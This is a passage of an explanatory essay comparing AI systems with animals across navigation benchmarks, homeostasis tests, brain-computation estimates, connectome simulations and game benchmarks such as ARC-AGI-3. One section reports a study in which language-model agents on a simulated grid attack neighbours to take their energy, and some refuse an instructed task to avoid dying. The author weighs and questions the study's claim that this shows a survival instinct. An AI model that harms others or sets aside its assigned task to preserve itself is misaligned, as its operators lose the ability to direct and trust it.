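GPT-4o had the best average of the three models tested on this version. With a map from above, its score for finding shortcuts rose to only 25.9%. But it scored 98.8% at picking out target characters in a text grid, compared with 96% for people. When blocks were presented in text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered the order in which they lit up almost as well as people did. So these models could handle some spatial information when it came as text and they didn't have to move around.

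Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals. That may well have been true in 2024, but they tested no animals on these tasks and compared the models only with people and with chance. The animals whose navigation they cite as evidence are all birds and mammals.

A smaller study, *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?* (Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does include animals' scores. It builds on an earlier experiment in which mice explored a maze of repeatedly forking corridors in complete darkness and found water at one spot. Seventeen people explored a virtual copy of the maze, seeing only 1.5 tiles ahead. In an hour, the mice collected an average of 18.6 rewards and the people 16.4. Three of the ten mice and five of the 17 people suddenly became much more efficient, as if they had understood the layout.

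The AI systems were o1-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, and a deep Q-learning agent, which uses a neural network instead of a table of values. At each step, they received information only about whether there was a wall, a reward or nothing in front of them, behind them and on each side. Neither system collected any rewards.

The researchers then added the agent's coordinates and the direction it was facing. The Q-learning agent found the best route after 100,000 steps. The language model collected a few rewards in 600 steps, fewer than mice or people collected in a similar time. Its run stopped there because the record of its moves had reached the model's input limit. The run took about seven hours and cost $15.

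The human players would walk 600 steps in less than seven minutes, so this is a short trial for the language model. Guimarães and colleagues also point out that they tested only two kinds of agent, and that a program with built-in knowledge of grids could solve the maze easily. The more interesting result is that neither agent made progress until the researchers gave it its coordinates. A mouse, or a bee flying home from a flower, has to keep track of its position from its own movements.

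### Fair tests, and the missing insects

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate language models should learn from research on animal cognition, where researchers have long had to draw conclusions about minds from behaviour alone. They set out five principles for doing so and apply them to transitive inference, such as working out that A beats C from the facts that A beats B and B beats C.

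MaBouDi and colleagues used cards that set number against other visual cues, which shows why animal researchers' experience is useful. A similar check on CheeseBench would be to run the water maze without the platform's symbol. A model that still went to the right place would have to be using the landmarks.

Most of these tests come from work with rodents or other vertebrates. The Animal-AI study, CheeseBench, SPACE and the maze comparison include no scores for worms or insects. The next section covers image classification, where honeybees and machines have been compared more directly.

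Transitive inference would be another good candidate for a controlled experiment. In 2019 Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues trained paper wasps on overlapping pairs of colours, and the wasps then tended to choose correctly between two colours they had never seen together. Researchers could give a language model the same pairs and feedback. They would have to replace the colours with arbitrary symbols and leave out any explanation, because stating "A beats B" in plain English would make the problem easier than the one the wasps solved.

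We can reasonably guess that a model that matches a mouse on a memory task, such as the radial arm maze, would be ahead of a wasp. The shuttle box results suggest that we shouldn't assume this for every task, because the simplest learner in the study did better there than Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average.

### Keeping two quantities in balance

Nearly all the tests so far require reaching only one goal, whereas an organism has to keep several conditions within safe limits at once for as long as it lives. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do this in about the simplest setting possible, with no space to move through and nothing to find.

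In their first homeostasis task, the model controls one quantity, H, which might stand for the level of energy in a body. At each step it chooses an amount, a, to add:

H<sub>t+1</sub> = H<sub>t</sub> + a<sub>t</sub> + Δ<sub>t</sub>

The random change Δ is a whole number from −5 to 3, so H falls by 1 per step on average if the model does nothing. The model earns 1 point for each unit it adds. But once H is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. As in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, too much is penalized as heavily as too little. Each trial lasts 100 steps, and the model can read the full history of its actions and rewards.

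Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran ten trials each with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. Both mostly kept H near its target, adding more when it was low and waiting when it was high.

The second task has two such quantities, A and B. They don't affect each other, so a model could do the first task twice at every step. Both models often failed. Typically they did well for a while and then neglected one quantity or kept adding to the other long after it had passed its target.

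In one trial, GPT-4o mini added increasingly large amounts to B, eventually more than 300 units at a time. By the end, B was nearly 11,000 units above its target of 100. At step 99, the model added 325 units, which earned 325 points but brought a penalty of about 110,000. Meanwhile, it kept A within a few units of its target. A simple rule like a thermostat's, which adds whatever is missing and otherwise adds nothing, would have prevented the excess in B.

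In a different task, the model has to build up two totals, A and B, with at most 10 units to divide between them at each step. The larger a total is, the less reward another unit brings. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split and then put all 10 units into A at every step, until A stood at 1,076 and B at 154. Its last 10 units earned about 0.9 points, but would have earned about 6.3 in B.

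The models also did poorly with a renewable resource, which regrows faster when there is more of it, up to a limit of 20 units. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. At the end of one trial, it was taking two, three and four units in rotation from a full stock, although it could have taken five every time without the stock falling.

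Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the models may be copying the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. If the last few numbers in the history went up, the most likely next number is higher. They also consider whether training teaches models to treat more of anything as better. They don't test either explanation.

We can't tell from the paper how common the failures are, because it reports no overall scores and its examples are meant to illustrate what went wrong. Some trials went well from start to finish. Both models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones may not have the problem.

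The slime mould has no neurons, but it keeps its protein and carbohydrate in balance because its body constantly regulates its intake. The language models evidently understood the goal, but they had to reconstruct it from text at every step, which proved fragile over time.

### Language models in worlds where they can die

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used eight language models to control agents on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and a food source supplies 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

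All the agents found food, and they made more long moves than a random walker would, which helps when food is scattered. They collected two to three times as much energy when a list of coordinates described their surroundings as when a map drawn in text characters did.

Masumori and Ikegami then placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83.3% of trials, and the two Gemini models attacked in 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. GPT-4.1 did neither. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had about six trials, so 83.3% probably means five out of six.

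In another experiment, the prompt told each agent to collect a treasure to the north. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always followed the instruction when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when a strip of deadly poison lay across it. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction every time, even when they had to cross the poison.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing, without anyone programming it. The evidence for this is weak, but it would be an important result for the comparison with organisms, because even a bacterium has the goal of keeping itself alive, and AI systems seem to lack it.

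The prompt includes the rule that agents without energy die, and it lists attacking and killing others as a way to get more. It doesn't tell the agents to survive, but a model trained on many stories and played-out games could easily treat survival as the aim. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83.3% to 16.7% but made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A goal should hold up under varied conditions, and GPT-4o's apparent goal of surviving at its neighbour's expense was much weaker with that sentence added.

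The poison experiment also doesn't show whether survival was a final goal or only a subgoal of collecting the treasure. The prompt warned that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon. The three models that always went ahead advanced only 6.7 squares on average, about half as far as on the safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have had a good reason to turn back. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could let the poison kill the agent just after it picks up the treasure.

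Within the simulation, an agent's existence depends on what it does, so it would have some agency as Solé and colleagues define it. But the language model controlling the agent is no more at risk than the chess program on its server. When an agent dies, the same weights control the next agent in the next trial.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a richer world of this kind. Its agents also need energy and can reproduce, but they have limited lifespans and can leave texts on the grid that remain after they die. Later agents can read, change and build on these texts, so the environment becomes more complex over time. The researchers gave the agents no objective. Some populations developed cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government, and families of texts branched off from earlier ones.

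A worm also changes its surroundings, by eating bacteria and laying eggs, but it can't leave instructions for later worms. In this world, the language models' own abilities make their environment more complex than a worm's. It is harder to judge whether their goals are more complex. The models had been trained on text about governments and the division of labour, so they may have been reproducing familiar human arrangements rather than inventing what their situation required. The analysis also used language models to label the agents' behaviour from the records, and a language model may too readily label a few notes about sharing food as a government.

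## Estimates and simulations: computing power and copied nervous systems

A machine and an animal can rarely take the same test, so some researchers compare what is inside them. They estimate how much computation it would take to do what a brain does, or they copy a nervous system into a computer and see how the copy behaves.

### Counting a brain's operations

Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer can do each second. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. An estimate for a brain describes the power of a computer that could match the brain's performance with the right software, since brains don't work by floating-point arithmetic.

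Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to make the estimate. He gives most weight to one that counts the brain's parts. Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. The computer has to calculate how each spike affects the receiving neuron, and then whether that neuron fires:

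FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

A human brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith estimates that each one carries between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second. If a spike only changes the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, one addition is enough to represent it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike in case more detail is needed. Multiplying these figures gives between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s for the signals crossing synapses, and he thinks the same range could plausibly cover firing decisions and learning too. He considers 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough for a human brain's tasks.

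The other three methods are mostly useful as checks:

- Take a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and scale up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated a billion calculations per second for the retina and from that 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.
- Work out how many operations the brain's energy supply could pay for, given the physical minimum for each. This gives an upper limit of about 10<sup>22</sup> per second.
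- Compare how much information moves around inside brains and computers. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and hadn't vetted its results.

Published estimates differ by much more than Carlsmith's range. One reason is that many older estimates assumed a firing rate of about 100 spikes per second, which multiplies the answer by at least 100. By one calculation, however, an average of just 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Another reason is that researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed brain simulations, estimated that simulating the human brain's molecules would take about 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP/s.

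Even a correct estimate of this kind would show only how much computing power is enough. A machine might do the same tasks with far less by working differently, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

### The calculation for a honeybee

Eleni Shor, in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, applied Carlsmith's figures to the honeybee, with a million neurons and a billion synapses. Shor assumed that bee neurons work like human ones and was very unsure whether this is reasonable. The inputs give this range:

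| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes crossing synapses | 10<sup>9</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Firing decisions | 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>6</sup> = 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Total FLOP/s | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

The high total is 5,500 times the low one. Shor's central estimates are 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s for the synapses and 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for the firing decisions, for a total of 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

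Most of the high total comes from firing decisions, and their cost depends on which model of a neuron we use. Carlsmith gives the cost of several, which we can multiply by a bee's million neurons:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a bee |
|---|---|---|
| The simple rule used in many artificial networks, applied every hundredth of a second | 100 | 10<sup>8</sup> |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
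| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the currents through the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| A seven-layer artificial network that imitates a detailed model of one neuron | 10 billion | 10<sup>16</sup> |

The network in the last row imitates a neuron from the cerebral cortex, which bees don't have, so its computing requirements may not apply to them. Carlsmith also doubts that the network needs to be so large, and its makers expected that a smaller one could imitate the neuron.

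A graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020 could do around 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, about 90 times the high total for a bee. If any of the first three models is good enough, something other than computing power has kept engineers from building a machine with a bee's abilities. If only the last model is good enough, they would need about 100 of these processors.

### Matching pictures

Shor's interest in bees came from a 2020 draft report in which Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated when people might develop transformative AI. Cotra assumed that running such a system would take roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses. Animal brains offer a way to check this approach. If computing power is a good guide to ability, an AI model that uses as much of it as a bee should be about as capable as a bee. Cotra thought this was true of vision. Shor, then an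 intern at Open Philanthropy, which had also published Carlsmith's report, looked for a task that could test the idea.

The best match was an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a chamber and saw a sample picture. It then flew to a place where it could see four more pictures, one from each of four categories: star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Each had a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water.

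Over three days, each bee made about 80 rewarded visits, in which the correct picture was always identical to the sample. The researchers then changed the task so that the correct picture matched the sample only in category. The bees chose it about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. They had done about equally well with identical pictures, so the change seems to have made the task little harder for them. Shor suspects that the bees mostly had trouble seeing the pictures, which would have had only about 20 by 20 pixels' worth of detail from where the bees chose.

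The researchers moved the correct picture around so that the bees couldn't memorise its position, and a control test ruled out smell. But they kept rewarding correct choices during the category test, in which each bee made about 28 visits, so the bees may have learned a little as they went. To limit this, the researchers let each bee make only about two visits at a time and repeated the original training in between.

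Shor compared the bees with an image classifier that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. Given one example from each of five categories, in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, it classified new pictures correctly 72.8% of the time. Shor estimates that the bees' 60% with four options would correspond to about 55% with five. But the classifier's pictures were probably easier, since two of the bees' four categories were flowers that look much alike. Shor therefore treats the two performances as broadly comparable.

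The computing power differs much more. Shor reached the ratio as follows:

1. A similar but larger network needs about 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP to process a picture of 112 by 112 pixels.
2. Lee's network has 12 layers instead of 18, and its pictures are 32 pixels wide. It should therefore need 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> × (12/18) × (32/112)² FLOP, or about 2.7 × 10<sup>7</sup>. (Shor wrote 122 instead of 112 at this step and got 2 × 10<sup>7</sup>.)
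3. The parts of a bee's brain that do most of the learning and visual processing make up about a third of it, which gives about 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s.
4. If a bee takes five seconds to choose, it uses 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP.

The classifier needs roughly 1,000 times less computation per picture by Shor's figures, or about 740 times less with the width corrected. The correction matters much less than the other uncertainties. The low and high totals for the bee's brain give ratios of about 12 and 67,000. The five-second figure is also a guess. The bees in MaBouDi and colleagues' experiment took about 0.6 seconds to land on a flower they were confident about, although that task was easier. At that speed, the central ratio would be about 90 and the lowest would be less than 2.

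The bees needed fewer examples than the classifier. Both saw only one example per category in the test, but the classifier had already practised on many similar classification problems. The bees had practised only on finding identical pictures, yet they still managed to match by category. Shor estimates that they needed orders of magnitude fewer practice problems. Evolution may have given them a head start, but if so we might expect them to have done better on flowers than on landscapes, and they didn't.

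Shor's ratio also leaves out training, and a commenter on the post objected that most of the computation in machine learning happens then. Carlsmith gives the example of a well-known image classifier that uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10<sup>19</sup> to train. It would have to classify a billion pictures to use as much computation as its training did. We could count evolution as the bee's training, but nobody knows how much of evolution went into the ability to match pictures.

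### One task against many

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said that a system trained for one task should do it more efficiently than an animal that evolved to do many. He gave three reasons why the comparison might be unfair to the bee. The bee also uses its eyes to judge distance and detect movement, it can probably classify a wider range of pictures, such as stylised ones, and it may sometimes recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere because it wants something else. In that last case, the 60% figure would underestimate how well it sees.

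Shah's rough guess was that these problems called for a correction factor of about 50. Shor had inferred that if a machine needs 1,000 times less computation than a bee, transformative AI might need 1,000 times less than a human brain. Shah applied his correction to this inference and thought 20 times less was more reasonable, because transformative AI would need a much broader understanding of the world than an image classifier does. Shor's ratio moved Cotra's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2035, though Shor advised readers to move only to 2045. Shah arrived at a similar date.

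A more basic problem for the comparison with simple organisms is that the ratio measures efficiency at one skill. Shor mentions that people use a few quadrillion times more computing power than a desktop computer to add numbers, but this does not mean that the computer has a more complex environment or more complex goals than a person.

The bee had to find its way into the maze, choose a tube, drink and return to the hive, and each movement changed what it saw next. The classifier labeled pictures, and its labels had no effect on which picture came next. The classifier also couldn't go hungry or leave to look for food. The results come from a 2004 experiment and a 2019 classifier, so they have little bearing on how AI agents in 2026 compare with bees.

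Another commenter suggested asking how much of a bee's behaviour we could reproduce by combining many machine-learning systems in a drone. This would be a better test of environments and goals, because the drone would have to do everything with one body and decide what to do first. People who build simulations of whole animals attempt something similar, but they try to copy the animal's own nervous system.

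### Turning a wiring diagram into a running brain

A connectome is a static map of a nervous system's neurons and connections. To simulate the nervous system from this map, researchers have to add rules for how each neuron responds to the signals it receives.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for 127,400 neurons of the adult fruit fly. Electron microscope images provided the number of synapses between each pair of neurons. For each neuron, another team had already predicted which chemical it releases, which determines whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Shiu and colleagues then gave every neuron the same two equations:

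dv/dt = (g − (v − V<sub>rest</sub>)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

v is the neuron's voltage and V<sub>rest</sub> is its resting level, −52 millivolts. The input from other neurons, g, jumps whenever a spike arrives and fades over about 5 milliseconds (τ). This input pushes the voltage up or down, while the voltage leaks back towards its resting level over about 20 milliseconds (T). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to −52.

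The researchers took most of the numbers from earlier studies of flies. They had to choose only one themselves, the amount a single synapse adds to g, which they set at 0.275 millivolts. If one neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto another, a spike adds 27.5 millivolts to g, but the voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts because both g and the voltage fade. The receiving neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so one spike isn't enough, but two such neurons spiking at the same moment can make it fire.

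Without training the model on any task, the researchers switched on its sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others became active. One of them was the motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's proboscis, the mouthpart it extends to feed. This neuron became active in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs when the researchers randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections.

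Shiu and colleagues then tested the model against live flies by switching on chosen neurons with light. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten of them did. So did four of the other 95 types, which the model had predicted would have no effect. The model also correctly predicted that certain taste neurons discourage feeding, though biologists had thought they attracted the fly to food.

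The experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 testable predictions. That figure is high partly because most neurons don't affect the proboscis. In the comparison of 106 types, always predicting "no effect" would have been right 87% of the time, while the model was right 95% of the time. It is therefore more impressive that ten of the model's 11 predictions of an effect were correct. On the remaining predictions, outside this comparison, its accuracy was 84%.

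The model also reproduced the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae when they are touched. But it had no body or surroundings, so "feeding" and "grooming" mean only that the right output neurons became active. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, so inhibiting them at rest has no effect, and some of its wrong predictions were about inhibitory neurons. It also doesn't simulate learning or hunger.

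The model's lack of hunger matters most for the question of goals. A living fly's choice between food and a mate depends on how hungry it is. The model's proboscis neuron responds to sugar the same way no matter how much the fly is supposed to have eaten. Shiu and colleagues have copied one of the fly's feeding reflexes, but not its goal of staying fed.

### A body and somewhere to use it

In *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025) started with the body. They photographed a female fruit fly under a microscope and built a simulated one from 67 parts, with joints that can move in 102 ways. A physics program calculates gravity, air forces on the wings, and the grip of the feet.

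Only the simulated fly's body is copied from a real fly. To control it, the researchers trained artificial neural networks by reinforcement learning, rewarding them more the more closely the simulated fly followed real flies' movements. They used recordings of 216 flights, totaling 43 seconds, and about 64 minutes of walking. Such imitation is common in this field. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, simulated animals that learn by exploration alone may move unnaturally, so researchers have also trained simulated rats and mice to copy recorded movements.

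The trained fly could walk, turn and fly along paths it hadn't practised. Vaxenburg and colleagues then added simple eyes of 32 by 32 pixels and a second network that learned to steer. One task was to keep a constant height above bumpy ground, and the other was to fly along a winding trench without touching the walls. The terrain changed every time, and the fly's typical error in height was less than half a millimetre in both tasks.

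Keeping its height is a goal of this fly by the definition in the first section, because it succeeds over varied terrain. But the researchers set the height and speed it had to maintain, and the trench contained no food, mates or predators. Its movements are much more like a real fly's than its goals or environment are.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, whose team includes Philip Shiu, joined a copied fly brain to a simulated body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the simulated fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to groom when virtual dust collects on it, walks on and starts to eat. The brain is Shiu and colleagues' model, and the body comes from another research group. Every 15 milliseconds, the simulation passes signals from the body's senses to the brain and from the brain to the body.

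The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports a claim by Eon Systems, but the company's own account is more modest. The simulation uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. For example, two kinds control turning and one controls forward speed. The team chose by hand how strongly each would affect the body. The commands then go to walking controllers that learned from recordings of real flies, so the copied brain influences where the simulated fly goes but not how it moves its legs. The simulation also includes a model of the visual system, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does.

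We therefore can't tell from the demonstration how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring. Eon Systems could find out by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, and checking whether the simulated fly still reached the food. The company doesn't report such a test, but it says its results don't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* describes a more direct use of the wiring. Its network, flyGNN, uses the fly's connectome as its structure and controls a simulated body that can start walking, go straight and turn. Networks of this type normally learn through training what to pass along each connection, so flyGNN probably copies only the layout of the connections from the fly.

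Better maps should reduce the guesswork about how the brain connects to the body. In June 2026 *Nature* published a connectome of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that earlier maps of the brain left out how it interacts with the rest of the body. The new map shows many local circuits that work together to coordinate behaviour. If much of the control is local, a simulation that replaces everything below the brain with a trained controller leaves out part of what produces the fly's behaviour.

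### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be much easier to copy. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its nervous system in 1986, decades before anyone mapped a fly's, and the OpenWorm project has been working on a simulation since 2011. But in 2020 Stephen Larson, one of the project's leaders, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system.

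In 2024 a team led from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published BAAIWorm, which connects a detailed model of part of the worm's nervous system to a soft body in a simulated three-dimensional fluid. The simulated worm moves towards an attractive source in a zigzag, as real worms do. The researchers used the connectome to determine which neurons were connected, but they had to adjust the strengths of the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. A full copy would have to do other things too, such as learn to avoid harmful bacteria and take more risks when hungry.

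Computing power isn't what holds these projects back. Carlsmith's formula gives at most about 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s for a worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, and the $10,000 processor from 2020 could do about 300,000 times as much. (Most of the worm's neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, so the formula fits it poorly, but the margin is enormous.)

The main difficulty is that the map shows which neurons are connected, but not how strongly one affects another. It also leaves out the chemicals that neurons release, which drift to cells they have no synapse with. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings from *C. elegans* in which the wiring alone was a poor guide to how activity spread between neurons. Their fly model also ignores these drifting chemicals, yet it did well on feeding and grooming. A fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons as a worm's whole nervous system,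 so we can't judge from the number of neurons how hard an animal's behaviour will be to reproduce.

The difficulty of simulating a worm's nervous system doesn't show that the worm is doing something very sophisticated. Carlsmith points out that we may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but this doesn't mean the hurricane can do what the supercomputer can. A worm's neurons may likewise be hard to model because they are messy, while the behaviour they produce is fairly simple. An engineer who only wanted a machine that finds bacteria could ignore most of the mess.

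Researchers have had a map of the 302 neurons in the worm C. elegans for four decades and still can't fully reproduce what those neurons do, so they can't infer what an organism is able to do from its neuron count alone. Likewise, many language models have more weights than a bee has synapses, but we can't infer from this which environments they can cope with or what goals they pursue.

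## Benchmarks over time: unfamiliar worlds and long tasks

Researchers can find out which environments AI systems can cope with by testing them in unfamiliar ones and repeating the tests as the systems change. They have used games for this for decades. More recently they have added games without instructions, office work on a computer, and software tasks that take a skilled person hours.

### From one game to generated worlds

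In chess, the position changes but the board, rules and goal stay the same. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues turned a collection of Atari video games, including a bat-and-ball game like the one in the first section, into a test for AI agents. The games differed in their pictures, rules and scoring, but each game stayed the same every time it was played. The agent's reward was the points it scored. Two years later Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used one learning method on 49 of the games, though they trained a separate network for each.

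Such agents coped badly with small changes to a game. In 2017 Ken Kansky and colleagues moved the bat in Breakout slightly up the screen, and an agent trained on the usual version played much worse. A worm copes with bigger changes, such as its food being moved to the other side of the dish.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) generated its training worlds automatically. Its simulator, XLand, varies the terrain, the rules of the game and the other players. The physics and the agent's body stay the same, and the researchers give the agent its goal in each game. Each generation of agents learned partly by imitating the best agent of the generation before. The agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks kept out of training, and people couldn't do those either. But these tasks came from the same simulator, so the result shows breadth within XLand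 and is little evidence of how the agents would do in worlds with other physics or other ways of moving.

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays commercial video games, each with its own physics, menus and objects. The agent is a version of the language model Gemini that sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse. The researchers trained it in ten virtual worlds, then tested it in games it had never played. In Minecraft, it succeeded at 26 of 50 kinds of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, succeeded at two.

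People new to these games also struggled, succeeding on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of tasks in ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. However, they learned the basics of a game within two or three tasks, after which the researchers could no longer count them as beginners. The SIMA Team cautions against comparing the scores directly, because people often ran out of time, whereas the agent tended to explore badly.

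SIMA 2's breadth comes partly from its training on games. Without that training, the small version of Gemini it is based on succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the ten training worlds, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%.

The worlds can now look like almost anything. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a system that generates a world from a written description and lets a user move around in it. In a demonstration that reported no success rates, SIMA 2 found its way to landmarks in realistic towns and landscapes made by Genie 3, although it had trained only in games and research simulators. Google opened the system to some subscribers in the United States in January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*) and has since added real places from Street View, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*.

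These worlds are varied, but each is short-lived and allows few kinds of interaction. Genie 3 keeps a world consistent for a few minutes, while a roundworm that has lost a patch of food keeps searching nearby for about 15 minutes. Agents in these worlds mostly just move around, whereas a worm's surroundings also feed it, dry it out and infect it.

SIMA 2 can pursue far more goals than an Atari agent because anyone can type in a new one, but a user normally chooses its goals. In one experiment, the researchers had a second copy of Gemini invent tasks in place of the user and a third score SIMA 2's attempts from 0 to 100. By training on these scored attempts, SIMA 2 could learn new skills in ASKA without further human demonstrations. It was still following instructions, although a person no longer wrote each one.

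### Games without instructions

In most of these worlds, someone tells the agent what to achieve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 puzzle games without stated goals, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing explains what the keys do or how to complete a level.

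*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes one game in which small patterned tiles show which neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. The player first has to notice that clicking changes a tile's colour, then work out that the patterns are instructions. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Except in the easy opening levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed less than once in 10,000 tries. By comparison, random actions scored 38% in CheeseBench, the set of rodent tasks drawn in text.

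The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the testers stop a run at five times the baseline, when completing the level would earn only 4%.

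Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose a system plays a game with six levels, matches the baseline on the first four, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth (which scores 0.25) and fails the sixth. The weights add up to 21, so its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score.

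### What the human score means

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each game completely, usually out of about ten who tried. A game can meet this standard even if most people can't solve it. For example, if each of ten players had a one-in-five chance of solving a game, it would pass about 62% of the time. The designers also revised or dropped games that turned out to be too hard.

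ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. In total, players completed a game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games by the formula above.

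momom2, a commenter on LessWrong, called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", which means choosing a method of analysis that gives the desired result. The complaint is partly justified, since one figure counts whether anyone succeeded and the other how efficiently a particular system played. But a correction wouldn't have changed the picture in March 2026. A typical person was solving a good part of these games, and the best AI systems were solving almost none.

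### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

The table shows scores on 55 private games, along with the harness, or surrounding software, that each model used.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.50% |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

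On the standard harness, the best score rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months. The later score came on harder games and is above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. OpenAI made both the estimate and the model, but anyone can check the estimate against the published records of play.

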